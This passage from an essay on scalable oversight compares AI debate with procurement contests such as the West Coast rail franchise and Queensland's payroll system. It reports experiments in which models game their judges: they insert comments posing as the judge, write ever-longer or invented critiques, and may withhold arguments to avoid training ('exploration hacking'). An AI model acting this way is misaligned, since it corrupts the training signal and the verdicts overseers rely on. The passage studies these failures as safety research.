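| In both answers | Nobody gains | A debater gains if it can offer an answer without the flaw | Critic gains by exposing it |
| In the question | Nobody gains | Nobody gains | Critic gains only if the judge may reject the answer because of it |

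Rewarding a critic for every rejection also gives it a reason to invent flaws, so the judge must be able to dismiss bad objections. The critics in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues seldom invented flaws, but those results do not show how a critic trained to win would behave.

The last row of the table matters because the judge's question determines what counts as a flaw. If the judge has to decide only whether a bid meets the published requirement, and the requirement doesn't mention technical data, a critic gains nothing by pointing out that the buyer will depend on one contractor for decades. The safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues has a similar problem. In the version published online by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), debaters argue about questions such as whether an answer is true or whether a research paper contains untrue claims. Buhl and colleagues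 acknowledge that an AI system might slip in misleading but not false statements. They also propose asking whether the paper is informative, which gives a critic more to object to.

### Arguments that debaters never try

Training reinforces only what a model does, so a reward for exposing flaws has no effect on a model that never tries exposing them during training. UK AISI uses the term *exploration hacking* for a model that avoids certain highly rewarded strategies so that training will not reinforce them. For example, debaters might hold back good counterarguments that they do not want people to know about. This resembles a shared silence, except that the rules of the debate would reward speaking and the model keeps quiet because it has some other aim.

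Models can also miss good arguments by accident, if training settles into a pattern that small changes do not improve. In either case, the scores level off much as they would if the debaters had found their best strategies.

The sketch compares debate with an ideal process, too large to run, in which human judges would assess every possible argument and counterargument. A real debate follows only one branch of this process, and its verdict matches the ideal one only if the debaters choose their arguments well. The sketch therefore assumes that training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium, in which neither could do much better by arguing differently. It also requires "exploration guarantees", evidence that the models are not missing large rewards by leaving strategies untried. UK AISI states that nobody yet knows how to obtain robust guarantees of this kind, and treats this as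 a major gap.

One of its early ideas is to generate many answers from a trusted model and use the best one to estimate how much reward a debater could gain by exploring further. Another is to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, this is some evidence that it was not exploration hacking.

Constant-sum rewards make it especially important to test each role separately. Suppose one model plays both the answerer and the critic, and never uses a counterargument that would raise the critic's average reward from 0.4 to 0.5 and lower the answerer's from 0.6 to 0.5. The model's average across the two roles is 0.5 either way, so evaluators can't tell from its overall score that it is holding the argument back.

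## How judges weigh rival arguments

Suppose both bridge firms do speak up. The steel firm uses the flood survey to show the county official that the concrete firm's foundation is too shallow. The concrete firm answers with eight pages about "scour countermeasures", arguing that a layer of heavy rock will protect the pier. The last of the four premises is that the official will now choose correctly. But the reply's length and vocabulary may impress the official more than its content deserves. Or the official may decide to ignore both firms, on the grounds that engineers will say anything to win a contract, and take the cheaper bid.

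### People before and after a debate

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues reported how 507 people, divided into five groups, answered questions like the one about supersonic aircraft. The researchers had written 100 such questions on ten scientific and technical subjects. In one group, people answered a question, read a debate, and then answered again. The share who were right rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In another group, people questioned a single consultant instead. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be chance, but they became more confident.

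The rise of 16 points probably overstates how much debate helped. About half the people in each group began with a false general belief, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed, so a starting accuracy near 50% would have been normal. The debate group started well below that and finished about 9 points above the consultancy group. With 80 to 90 people in each group, chance could easily produce a gap of that size. Better evidence for debate is that far more people in the debate group switched from the wrong answer to the right one than the reverse, though more than four in ten of the group were wrong at the end.

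People's confidence was a useful guide to which verdicts to trust. Among people who read a debate on their own question and judged it without AI partners, 61.3% were right. Among those who rated their confidence at least 75 out of 100, 74% were right. A supervisor could act on the confident verdicts and send the rest for further checks, but raising the threshold to 85 would leave barely a quarter of the verdicts to act on.

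AI judges gave mixed results:

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% (not significant) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% (not significant) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% (not significant) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The AI judges' training data probably included the facts being debated, so a debate was more likely to make their answers worse than better. Gemma-3-4B, a small model, started with mostly correct answers but abandoned them in response to the false side's arguments.

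The researchers also told some AI judges to hold a false general belief, to make them more like the mistaken people. Claude Sonnet 4 started at 13% with a false belief and fell to 8% after the debate, while copies with a true belief rose from 91% to 93%. The debate mostly strengthened what the judge already thought. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better, rising from 4% to 20% when it started with a false belief. These figures are hard to interpret because the researchers told the judges both to argue from their assigned view and to drop it if the debate gave good enough reasons. A model that kept its view may just have been following the first instruction.

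### The same evidence in a different style

A judge can also respond to how a debater argues. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, using four detective stories with known culprits. One AI debater accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the story had most often blamed. The judges read six speeches but not the story.

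In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's later speeches to exploit a known weakness in human judgment and left the other side's unchanged. The rewritten speeches were longer, used professional jargon, contained logical fallacies, or were meant to anchor the judge to early information. In half of these debates, the rewritten side was accusing the real culprit.

Each of 369 people judged one debate. On average, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four styles ranged from 7 to 11 points, but too few people saw each style to establish that any one works. The longer speeches also included an extra supporting reason, so length may not have been their only advantage.

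Liu and colleagues first screened the speeches, keeping a rewritten debate only if it won over at least one of six AI judges and lost none. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of styles selected for persuasiveness. This is a reasonable imitation of training, which also selects whatever persuades the judge.

Only 30% of the participants could say which side had used the manipulative style. Of those who could, 48% chose that side, compared with 63% of those who couldn't. Participants who cited physical evidence to explain their verdicts were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other explanations. Relying on physical evidence may be a good habit for judges to learn, or the physical evidence may have been clearer in the easier stories.

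Speaking order seemed to matter even more than style. Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. But each story always used the same order, so these figures come from two different pairs of stories, and one pair may have been harder.

The results of the two experiments are compatible because the experiments made different comparisons. Carro and colleagues compared the same people before and after a debate. Liu and colleagues compared debates with each other and had no group that decided without one, so they could not tell whether debate helped. Suppose the honest debater wins 58% of debates when both sides argue plainly, and a manipulative style raises a debater's win rate by 9 percentage points. If only the dishonest debater uses it, the honest debater wins 49%, and most of the benefit of debate is lost. If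 both use it and the effects cancel, the honest debater wins 58% again.

Whether the effects of a judge's weaknesses cancel out depends on the debate format. Two debaters with opposite answers can both write at length and use jargon, although an honest debater has less use for fallacies. When one system answers and another only criticises, their tasks differ, so a weakness in the judge may help one much more than the other.

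### Jurors and opposing experts

Courts have relied on rival experts for much longer than AI researchers have. Levett's *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science* recounts that the US Supreme Court's *Daubert* decision described opposing expert testimony as an effective safeguard against bad science. That is true only if hearing an opposing expert makes jurors more *sensitive*, meaning better at telling good research from bad. It might instead make them more *sceptical*, meaning they believe all experts less.

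An invented example shows the difference. Half the studies that jurors hear about are sound and half are flawed.

| Jurors | Believe a sound study | Believe a flawed study | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No opposing expert | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| Opposing expert makes them sceptical | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| Opposing expert makes them sensitive | 60% | 30% | 65% |

In a 2008 experiment, opposing experts made mock jurors more sceptical of a defence expert, regardless of the quality of the research that expert described. The jurors read a trial transcript in which the defence expert described either sound or flawed research. Some transcripts had no opposing expert, some had one who gave standard testimony for the prosecution, and some had one who addressed the faults in the defence expert's methods. Jurors convicted more often when an opposing expert appeared, whether or not that expert had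 discussed the methods and whether or not the methods were sound.

Research on eyewitnesses has produced similar results. Courts sometimes let a psychologist explain to jurors why witnesses make mistakes, a role similar to a critic's. *An Examination of the Causes and Solutions to Eyewitness Error* cites a summary of 12 experiments from before 1995. Such testimony made jurors more sceptical of eyewitnesses in 10 of them. Eight of those 10 also allowed a test of sensitivity, which increased in only two.

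In a later experiment, 155 mock jurors considered a sexual assault case in which the prosecution relied on a hair comparison. Acquittals rose when an expert for the defence explained the limits of the comparison, while instructions from the judge had no effect. The experiment could not show whether jurors had become more sensitive to the quality of the evidence or more sceptical of all experts. The hair evidence was invalid in every version of the trial, so either change would have increased acquittals.

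*Individual versus group decision making* offers clearer support for cross-examination as a safeguard. Mock jurors heard two experts whose research differed in quality. Cross-examination that exposed the flaws in the weaker research made jurors more sensitive to the difference, partly because it gave them something useful to discuss in deliberation. Some earlier experiments may have missed this benefit because their jurors never deliberated.

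General scepticism may arise partly because jurors turn to motives when they cannot follow an argument. *The Impact of Expert Witness Knowledge on Perceived Credibility* cites an experiment in which jurors paid attention to an expert's fee and number of court appearances only when the testimony was complex. Looking at motives does not help jurors choose when both sides pay their experts. An objection that jurors can check, like the flood survey, avoids this problem.

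The mock-jury results also matter for interpreting experiments on AI debate. If four-fifths of a model's answers are wrong, a critic can raise the judge's accuracy just by making the judge suspicious. Likewise, if four-fifths of studies were flawed, the sceptical jurors in the table above would be right 56% of the time and the original jurors 44%, although neither group could tell a sound study from a flawed one. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, helpful critics led judges to catch more wrong answers without rejecting many more right ones, which suspicion alone would not do.

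### When debaters train against the same judge

In training, the same judge decides thousands of debates, which gives a model many chances to learn the judge's weaknesses. A model that exploits them to earn reward, instead of doing the task better, is *reward hacking*.

In their August 2026 training experiment, Kenton and colleagues compared how fast this happens with and without a critic. A Gemini 2.5 Flash model learned to answer competition mathematics problems. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself and did not change during training. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress. In one-sided training, the judge saw only the model's solution. In debate training, it also saw a critique, which the same model wrote while acting as critic.

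In one-sided training, the judge's approval kept rising while the model's accuracy peaked and then fell. The model had learned to insert comments posing as the judge or a critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, the judge's verdicts remained accurate for much longer, and the model's accuracy stayed near its peak. The peak was also slightly higher: 74.7%, compared with 72.6% in one-sided training and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded the model for right answers directly. Debate therefore closed

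(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the gap. Two percentage points are not many, and debate training took longer to reach its peak. The stability is worth more, because developers who have no answer key cannot tell when accuracy has started to fall and so don't know when to stop.

In a related test, Kenton and colleagues showed the judge two solutions by the same model, with no critique of either, and rewarded the one the judge preferred. The model learned to exploit the judge faster than in one-sided training, because the judge chose on grounds other than correctness. Procurement has the same form when bidders submit proposals but don't criticise each other's. The test suggests that rebuttal protects the judge more than a second offer does, but it was preliminary, and a buyer's evaluation team may resist salesmanship better than a small AI model does.

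### An extra round for a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written assessment to fewer than 50 words, so it could no longer work through most problems for itself. Its verdicts deteriorated very quickly in one-sided training. A critique slowed the deterioration, and adding a rebuttal from the answering model slowed it further. With both, the answering model was nearly as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and a critique alone. The rebuttal had made no difference with the normal judge.

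In the terms used earlier, more argument between the rivals substituted for part of the judge's expertise. However, the researchers had removed only the judge's time to think. The judge knew as much mathematics as before, so the experiment does not show that a rebuttal would help a judge who had never learned any.

The arguments were often bad. When arguing before the weakened judge, the critic made up quotations from the solution and claimed that the answering model had misread the question. The answering model replied in bold type and capital letters. The judge still focused more on the mathematics when it had read both sides' arguments.

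### Critics that exploit the judge

Even the normal judge preferred long critiques. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote increasingly long critiques and won almost every debate, whether the solution was right or wrong. According to a plain-language account by Kenton and colleagues, the model's accuracy then collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words kept the contest balanced. But a critic may not be able to explain a subtle error in 150 words, so the limits also restrict useful objections. Kenton and colleagues think that without some such restriction, debate training will normally end with the critic exploiting the judge.

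The critic was told to be honest and to confirm correct solutions. It often confirmed them early in training, but by the end it rarely conceded anything, because its reward depended on rejection. Instead, it pointed out real gaps in the reasoning and made trivial complaints about the wording of the problem.

In a similar experiment earlier in 2026, a different team found much more severe exploitation of this kind. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B and the judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a far weaker model. In a four-turn version, the critic first agreed that the solution looked correct, then called it incomplete and inadequate in the last speech of the debate. After about 50 training steps, the judge had become like the sceptical jurors and was rejecting many more correct solutions.

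The answering model still became more accurate, and it learned more with this weak judge than in one-sided training. A judge can be much too harsh and still reward the right behaviour. For example, if a judge accepted 10% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones, a correct solution would be five times as likely to be accepted. For a similar reason, Kenton and colleagues accept a critic that lies. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer and keep only the answering role after training.

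A public buyer needs each verdict to be right, because the verdict decides which bridge the county gets. An official who rejects nine sound designs out of ten may end up with no bridge. Experiments that evaluate debate by the quality of the trained model's answers are therefore less relevant to procurement than experiments that measure the verdicts.

### Why the two training experiments differed

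Kenton and colleagues point to task difficulty. The Qwen model could already solve most of the other team's problems, so that team limited the model's reasoning to leave room for improvement. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and more capable models, and those models still had to learn both to solve problems and to criticise solutions. When real errors are scarce or easy to spot, a critic may have little to improve except its persuasiveness.

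The other team blamed its rules, which rewarded the critic for every rejection, did not penalize it for false objections, and let it speak last. These rules may well have caused the harm, but they cannot explain the difference between the experiments. Kenton and colleagues also rewarded the critic for every rejection, and in their main experiment they also let it speak last.

The remaining possible explanations are the word limits and the quality of the judge. When the other team used a copy of the Qwen model as the judge, false rejections rose more slowly. Yang and colleagues similarly found that meaningless padding swayed stronger AI judges much less than weak ones, but still swayed them. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, and the other team presented results from a single set of runs. Both teams also saw critics exploit the judge, and Kenton and colleagues found a way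 to contain this, so the teams disagree less than they appear to.

Researchers disagree about whether the critic needs training. The research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training with less computation by generating up to 50 solutions to a problem and picking those the judge rated highest. On programming problems, this selection lowered accuracy when the judge saw only the solution, and adding a critic removed the effect. A rebuttal helped further on programming and logic puzzles but did harm on formal proofs. Choosing the most effective critiques instead of ordinary ones made almost no difference. Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found that a critic that never changed was no better than no critic. The results may differ because selecting from 50 solutions rarely turns up a trick that beats a fixed critic, while thousands of training steps can teach one. Arcadia Alignment used only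 28 problems in its main tests and plans to compare its method with full training.

A last test by Kenton and colleagues suggests that the difficulty lies in persuading the judge. They rewarded a critic for classifying solutions correctly, and it soon learned to do so. When they then rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, whether by attacking a solution or supporting it, it improved only slowly. The critic could tell which solutions were correct, but the judge's verdicts may have been too erratic or too hard to change to reward it reliably for telling the truth.

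### Juries

If a debater can exploit one judge's weaknesses, several judges might outvote one who is misled. In the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026), a cognitive scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, proposes "debate-by-jury" for this purpose, but warns that when jurors share a bias, their vote can be worse than a single juror's verdict.

If each of seven jurors is independently right 60% of the time on ordinary questions, a majority will be right 71% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time on questions that involve a shared bias, a majority will be right on only 29% of those. The jury's overall accuracy therefore depends on how common such questions are.

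| Share of disputes that touch the shared bias | One juror is right | Majority of seven is right |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 56% | 63% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 44% | 37% |

If jurors share a bias, the jury may still perform well in a trial run where few disputes touch that bias. It could then do worse than a single judge once trained debaters have learned to steer disputes towards the bias. Choosing different AI models as jurors only partly solves this, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

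The evidence for human juries is modest. Carro and colleagues found that majority votes were right 62.5% of the time after a debate, up from 43.1% before it. Most of that gain came from the debate rather than the voting, since individuals who had read the same debates were right 61.3% of the time. Giving confident people more weight raised the figure to 65.3%, which fits the finding that their confidence was informative. Letting people discuss the debate for a few minutes did not improve accuracy. The mock jurors who benefited from deliberation had heard a cross-examination that picked out particular flaws, which may have given them more to discuss.

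Discussion led identical AI judges to conform to the majority. Researchers set up panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, assigning true beliefs to some copies and false ones to others. After the debate, judges in the minority changed their answers 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. Requiring the panel to agree raised the minority's rate to 54% and lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%. Judges in the minority gave way more often when they were right than when they were wrong.

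Discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% on panels of seven judges drawn from five models, but slightly lowered it on panels of seven identical judges. The mixed judges also had different invented personal backgrounds, so the benefit may not have come from the mix of models. Moving from three judges to seven did not reliably help any kind of panel.

### Letting the experts settle it

Another remedy reduces the amount of judging. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the contest with something closer to mediation. Two AI experts who have given different answers look for the *crux*, the premise or step on which their disagreement depends. After each exchange, either may keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree, or after five rounds, and a weaker model then gives the verdict.

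The researchers used 620 very hard multiple-choice questions from science and other academic fields. They kept only questions that just one of the two experts answered correctly. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, were far weaker than the experts.

| What the judge had to go on | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as experts | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 as experts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.2% | 19.9% |
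| Separate statements by both experts | 59.3% | 54.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% |
| *The better expert's own first answer* | *64.4%* | *64.9%* |

Averaged over both pairs of experts, judges were right 62.1% of the time with disagreement resolution and 49.2% with debate. With the first pair, however, judges did best with separate statements, where they read two independent cases and no exchange between the experts. Debate did worse than separate statements with both pairs, so the rebuttals made these weak judges less accurate. A judge who always accepted the better expert's first answer would have done better than disagreement resolution with the first pair and nearly as well with the second. Goldman's point about track records applies here, because a judge who knew which expert was usually right would have needed neither method.

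The cooperative method helped the weakest judges most. When Jiang and colleagues compared judges of different strength, using the first pair of experts, the method beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest group but trailed it by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the two stronger groups. Apparently, only the stronger judges could learn from watching the experts attack each other.

The weak judges gained because they had little left to decide. The experts reached agreement on at least 96% of the questions, and GPT-4o-mini accepted the agreed answer more than 99% of the time, so its accuracy depended almost entirely on theirs. Sometimes the expert with the right answer gave it up, which Jiang and colleagues call an "agreement trap", and the judge then accepted the wrong answer too.

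Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts are trying to find the truth, and they did not train them to win. They regard debate as equally vulnerable to dishonest experts. But debate at least rewards one expert for contradicting the other, and the cooperative method removes that protection. If the county official asked the two bridge firms for a joint recommendation, they could easily agree on four lanes.

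## Procurement competitions with and without a competent buyer

Governments have run many contests like the county's, and some officials weighed the rivals' claims much better than others. In three well-documented cases, Britain's transport department, the Australian state of Queensland and NASA each chose between firms that knew more about the work than the buyer did. Each time, a competing bidder gave the buyer some reason to doubt its choice.

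### The West Coast rail franchise

In 2012 Britain's Department for Transport held a competition for a contract to run trains between London and Glasgow for more than 13 years. Virgin had run them since 1997. Bidders competed mainly on the premiums they promised to pay the government. According to the National Audit Office's *Lessons from cancelling the InterCity West Coast franchise competition* (2012), First Group's premiums had a present value of £5.5 billion, £600 million more than Virgin's. Virgin's plans scored higher for deliverability, 64.5 to 60.9, but under the rules those scores counted only if the premiums were within £200 million of each other. On August 15 the department announced it intended to choose First Group.

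A company can promise a high premium by forecasting more passengers than it will get, and may earn good profits for years before it defaults. To guard against this, the department could require a bidder's parent company to commit a loan to cover losses. Riskier bids needed larger loans, so the department had to decide how far to believe a bidder's forecasts when it set the size of the loan.

The department had no method for this calculation when it invited bids. It adapted a model built for another purpose, which tested a franchise against 500 possible paths for the economy. The model's results were in 2010 prices, but officials did not realise that they had to add inflation, so they calculated First Group's loan as £252 million instead of about £355 million.

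The department also used two different figures for how strongly rail travel responds to the economy. If demand moves with GDP raised to the power *ε*, and GDP falls 10% below forecast, demand falls by

1 − 0.9^*ε*,

which is 14% if *ε* is 1.4 and 17% if it is 1.8. The department used 1.8 to adjust the bidders' forecasts but 1.4 to calculate the loans. Using 1.8 for the loans and adding inflation would have raised one bidder's loan by more than 250%.

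Virgin could not have pointed out either mistake in the model, because the department did not share the model with bidders and gave them only a simplified table. They could not work out their own loans from the table, since they did not know how far the department would mark down their forecasts. Several asked for more information, and the answers were sometimes slow, inaccurate or contradictory.

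On June 27 a committee abandoned the published method. It asked Virgin for £40 million, although the calculation showed that Virgin needed no loan, and cut First Group's figure from £252 million to £190 million, after allowing for £10 million of equity in the bid. The Department for Transport's *Report of the Laidlaw Inquiry* (2012), by a company chief executive who sat on the department's board, says that the department's outside lawyers raised a concern about this within days. Ministers were not told of the concern, and they received an inaccurate account of how officials had set the loans.

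Virgin wrote to the department several times in June and July, and on July 30 it raised the possibility of going to court. A senior committee asked the project team whether the process had been sound and accepted its assurance. Only two people from that meeting attended when the committee met again two working days later. The committee endorsed the award, and nobody ordered an independent review.

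Officials were supposed to choose without knowing which company had made which bid. Virgin's letters gave away the identity of the preferred bidder, so the department's most senior official and several others took no further part in the decision. This removed some of the people who might have ordered a review, although the National Audit Office thought that they could still have examined the process.

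Virgin sued on August 28, the day before the department was due to sign the contract. To prepare its defence, the department hired the accounting firm PwC, whose work revealed the error in the model. The department cancelled the competition on October 3.

The first of the four premises did not hold for the inflation error, because Virgin did not know about it. The error was found anyway because Virgin's lawsuit gave the department a reason to pay someone to check the model. The challenge signalled only that something might be wrong, which is less than debate is supposed to provide. It also depended on a court that the department could not ignore and accountants who could read the model.

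Checking whether a figure includes inflation takes no knowledge of railways. If the department had shown bidders the model, Virgin would have had a strong motive to find the error, because correcting it would have made First Group's bid more expensive to finance. But the department had also lost expertise. It had cut the staff working directly on rail by 20% to 30% in the year to May 2011, and it used no external financial advisers on the competition. The accounting firm Grant Thornton, which the department had commissioned to report on the new way of sharing risk, warned that if 2% of a bidder's forecast revenue was undeliverable, the loan might have to rise by at least £296 million. The National Audit Office could not establish what the department did with the report.

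Laidlaw found no evidence of bias against Virgin and took no view on who should have won. The challenge exposed a faulty calculation, but it may not have led to a better operator. Virgin kept the line under a two-year extension (Forster, 2012, *DfT’s reputation damaged by a calamitous West Coast story*). The Public Accounts Committee put the cost to taxpayers at £50 million or more (*MPs publish report on the West Coast franchise competition*, 2013).

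### Queensland's payroll system

In 2007 Queensland was trying to move its government departments onto shared payroll and finance systems. The work was well behind schedule, and the state decided to hand the rest of it to a single company. The retired judge Chesterman (2013), in *Queensland Health Payroll System Commission of Inquiry*, sets out what three firms asked for in a preliminary round and then in their final bids that October, in millions of Australian dollars:

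| Firm | Work offered | Preliminary price | Final price |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Payroll and finance | 156–190 | 98 |
| Accenture | Payroll and finance | 175 | 176 |
| Logica | Finance only | 116 | 118–120 |

An official with no knowledge of payroll software could have seen that IBM's final price needed explaining. It was 44% below Accenture's and at least 37% below IBM's own earlier estimate. IBM was offering to do the whole job for less than Logica wanted for part of it. All three firms had received the same new information between the two rounds, but only IBM's price had changed much.

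An Accenture executive also told the two responsible officials outright that the state's remaining budget of about $108 million was too small for the work, and that the state should not accept a price within it. The evidence for this warning is much firmer than the evidence for the one Northrop supposedly gave about the A-12.

The officials had some reason to discount the warning, because Accenture wanted a larger contract and might have said it even if it were false. But IBM had no interest in helping a competitor, and its earlier estimate supported Accenture's view. The state's experience also supported it, since the work had already been slower and more expensive than planned.

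A low price can have an innocent explanation, but the buyer has to ask for it. An IBM manager later told the inquiry that the firm had saved $25 million by leaving out travel, $14.5 million by accepting less profit, $10 million by using different staff and $3.8 million by charging lower rates. These savings total $53.3 million, which covers most of the $58 million drop from the bottom of IBM's earlier range but little more than half of the $92 million drop from the top. The state would also still pay for travel, but separately. IBM's explanations differed from witness to witness and did not persuade Chesterman, but he made no finding that the firm had knowingly bid too low.

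Nobody put these questions to IBM in 2007. The accountant who had assessed the preliminary prices could not lead the work on the final ones. Her replacement had joined three weeks before the bids arrived and had never worked on a government tender. She did not receive the earlier prices, so she could not have known that IBM's price had fallen, although the figures were in the state's files.

The state's formula for comparing the bids then treated the low price purely as an advantage. It divided each firm's quality score, out of 5, by its price in millions for the first phase:

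IBM: 3.38 / 78.5 = 0.043

Accenture: 3.31 / 123 = 0.027

With a perfect score of 5, Accenture would have reached only 0.041 and still lost. IBM would have stayed ahead even if its own score had fallen to 2.2. To win under this formula, a rival would have had to show that the price was wrong, since showing that IBM's plan was risky would hardly have been enough.

IBM proposed to calculate staff pay in Workbrain, a rostering and attendance program, instead of in SAP, the main payroll program. This promised a faster result, but the evaluation panels recognized a risk because they had seen no proof that it would work, and at first they preferred Accenture. A consultant running the process then urged them to reconsider and give more credit for innovation.

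| Panel | Accenture, first and final score | IBM, first and final score |
|---|---|---|
| Functional and business | 3.16, 3.05 | 2.63, 3.15 |
| Governance | 4.20, 3.90 | 3.20, 3.93 |
| Technology | 3.25, 3.03 | 3.00, 3.17 |
| Operations and support | 3.48, 3.48 | 3.32, 3.32 |

Officials also asked firms that used Workbrain whether it could do what IBM proposed. The supermarket chain Woolworths declined to answer. The rail company Pacific National had only 2,900 employees, far fewer than the state's health department. The hardware chain Bunnings did not connect Workbrain to SAP. None of this supported IBM's plan, but the panels kept the higher scores, and the state planned to manage the risk through the contract.

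Chesterman called the consultant's intervention grossly improper, though he found no evidence of corruption. He thought price had probably decided the outcome, and the formula's arithmetic supports that view.

By October 2008 the state had paid IBM about $32 million. IBM had met none of the contract's performance criteria, and it forecast that the full job would cost $181 million, slightly more than Accenture had bid. The state kept only the payroll system for its health department. Newman (2013), the state's premier, put the system's original price at $6.194 million, and Delimiter's *Anatomy of Qld Health IT disaster* reported that IBM eventually received $25.7 million for it. The system went live in March 2010 and failed to pay staff accurately. It then took about 1,000 employees to process each fortnight's pay, at an estimated cost of $1.2 billion over eight years.

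The gap between the bids was a good guide to the $181 million forecast. IBM blamed the increase on departments asking for more, which may partly explain it. The gap is a weaker guide to why the payroll system failed. The state never properly defined what the system had to do, and the system went live despite clear signs that it was not ready. Chesterman concluded that nobody can know how another contractor would have done. IBM rejected the inquiry's findings, according to iTnews.

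In Queensland the first three premises held reasonably well and the fourth failed. A rival knew of the problem, stood to gain by raising it, and told the right people, who could have checked much of the claim by comparing six prices. The state lacked someone experienced enough to make that comparison and independent enough to act on it. Accepting Accenture's price would have meant asking the Cabinet for a much larger budget, and IBM's bid let officials avoid that.

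### NASA's lunar lander

In April 2021 NASA chose SpaceX to build the spacecraft that would take astronauts down to the Moon. GAO's *Blue Origin Federation, LLC; Dynetics, Inc.-A Leidos Company* (2021) gives the three bids and NASA's ratings:

| Firm | Price | Technical rating | Management rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | $2.9 billion | Acceptable | Outstanding |
| Blue Origin | $6.0 billion | Acceptable | Very good |
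| Dynetics | $9.1 billion | Marginal | Very good |

A judge who looked only at the prices would have had more reason to doubt SpaceX than IBM, because SpaceX's price was 51% below the next bid, a wider gap than the one between IBM and Accenture. NASA was short of money too. It had wanted to choose two firms but could not afford even one at the payment schedules they proposed.

NASA had much more information. The three firms had worked closely with it for a year to develop their designs, according to the *Memorandum of Law* NASA wrote in response to Blue Origin's protest. For the final choice, NASA's specialists examined each proposal in separate technical, price and management panels. NASA's *Source Selection Statement* (2021) records that the specialists independently verified SpaceX's claims to exceed the performance requirements, including that its lander could wait in lunar orbit for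 100 days, when NASA had hoped for 90. They also identified drawbacks, such as a hatch more than 30 metres above the ground.

The low price may also have had an innocent explanation, because NASA had invited bidders to put in their own money. The panel had checked what the lander could do, but not what it would cost SpaceX to build. Because the price was fixed, SpaceX would bear any overrun first, but NASA would still suffer if the lander arrived late.

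The rivals' criticisms played no part in this decision. NASA judged each proposal without comparing it to the others, and the bidders did not review each other's work. Blue Origin and Dynetics made their criticisms later, in protests to the Government Accountability Office. They argued that NASA should have reopened the competition once it knew it could not afford two landers, that it had assessed the proposals unreasonably, and that it had excused SpaceX from a requirement.

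The last objection concerned flight readiness reviews, which check that a spacecraft is safe to launch. NASA's rules required a review at least two weeks before the launch of each element of the system. SpaceX planned fourteen launches twelve days apart, so under the strictest reading each review would have to take place before the previous launch. SpaceX had proposed only one review in total. NASA's contracting officer noticed this before the award and asked for additional reviews, including a single one for all the fuel tanker flights.

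GAO accepted that NASA had waived a requirement, but denied the protests because the two firms could not show any reasonable possibility that the waiver had harmed their chances. On the budget, it found that NASA had told bidders from the start that it might choose two firms, one or none. As in the tanker protest of 2008, GAO was deciding whether an agency had followed its rules, not which design was best.

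The rivals had therefore found a real fault, but NASA already knew about the reviews and had dealt with them in its own way. An expert buyer may have less to learn from its bidders' complaints. NASA still gained from competition, which gave it three designs and one price far below the others. In May 2023, after Blue Origin had also lost in court, NASA went back to having two suppliers by choosing Blue Origin to build a second lander.

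The documents from 2021 are good evidence that NASA could assess what SpaceX told it, but they cannot show that SpaceX was the right choice. NASA had planned the first crewed landing for 2024, and it did not happen that year.

The three contests fit a pattern in which rivals' warnings help only a buyer who can follow them up. But they also differ in country, size, technology and what the winner had to deliver, so even if NASA did best, three cases cannot establish that its expertise was the reason.

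### Advertising defence contracts

Statistical studies compare thousands of purchases and can isolate one cause at a time. In *Competition under Incomplete Contracts and the Design of Procurement Policies*, the economists Rodrigo Carril, Andres Gonzalez-Lira and Michael Walker examine what happens when the US Department of Defense tells more firms about a contract. Officials generally have to advertise a contract online if they expect it to be worth more than $25,000. A contract expected to cost $26,000 should otherwise be much like one expected to cost $24,000. If outcomes change abruptly at the threshold, advertising is the likely reason, as long as officials don't adjust their estimates to avoid advertising.

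Advertising increased competition and lowered the price at which the department awarded contracts. But it also led to more delays and cost overruns, mainly in complex purchases, where a contract cannot specify everything the buyer wants. The researchers estimated that simple changes to the advertising rule could save about 2% of spending.

A plausible reason is that an official who invites only familiar firms can leave out those that have performed badly for the department before. An open competition admits firms the official knows nothing about, and one of them may win with a low price and then do poor work. This hardly matters for a standard item, because the buyer can check on delivery that it is the right one. For complex work, the department may get a lower price but lose the benefit of what the official knows about the firms.

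This result limits the case for competition, but it does not show that competition needs an expert buyer, because the study compares contracts with more and less publicity and does not compare buyers by skill. The contracts were also worth about $25,000, far less than a payroll system or a lunar lander.

### Competent offices and competent officials

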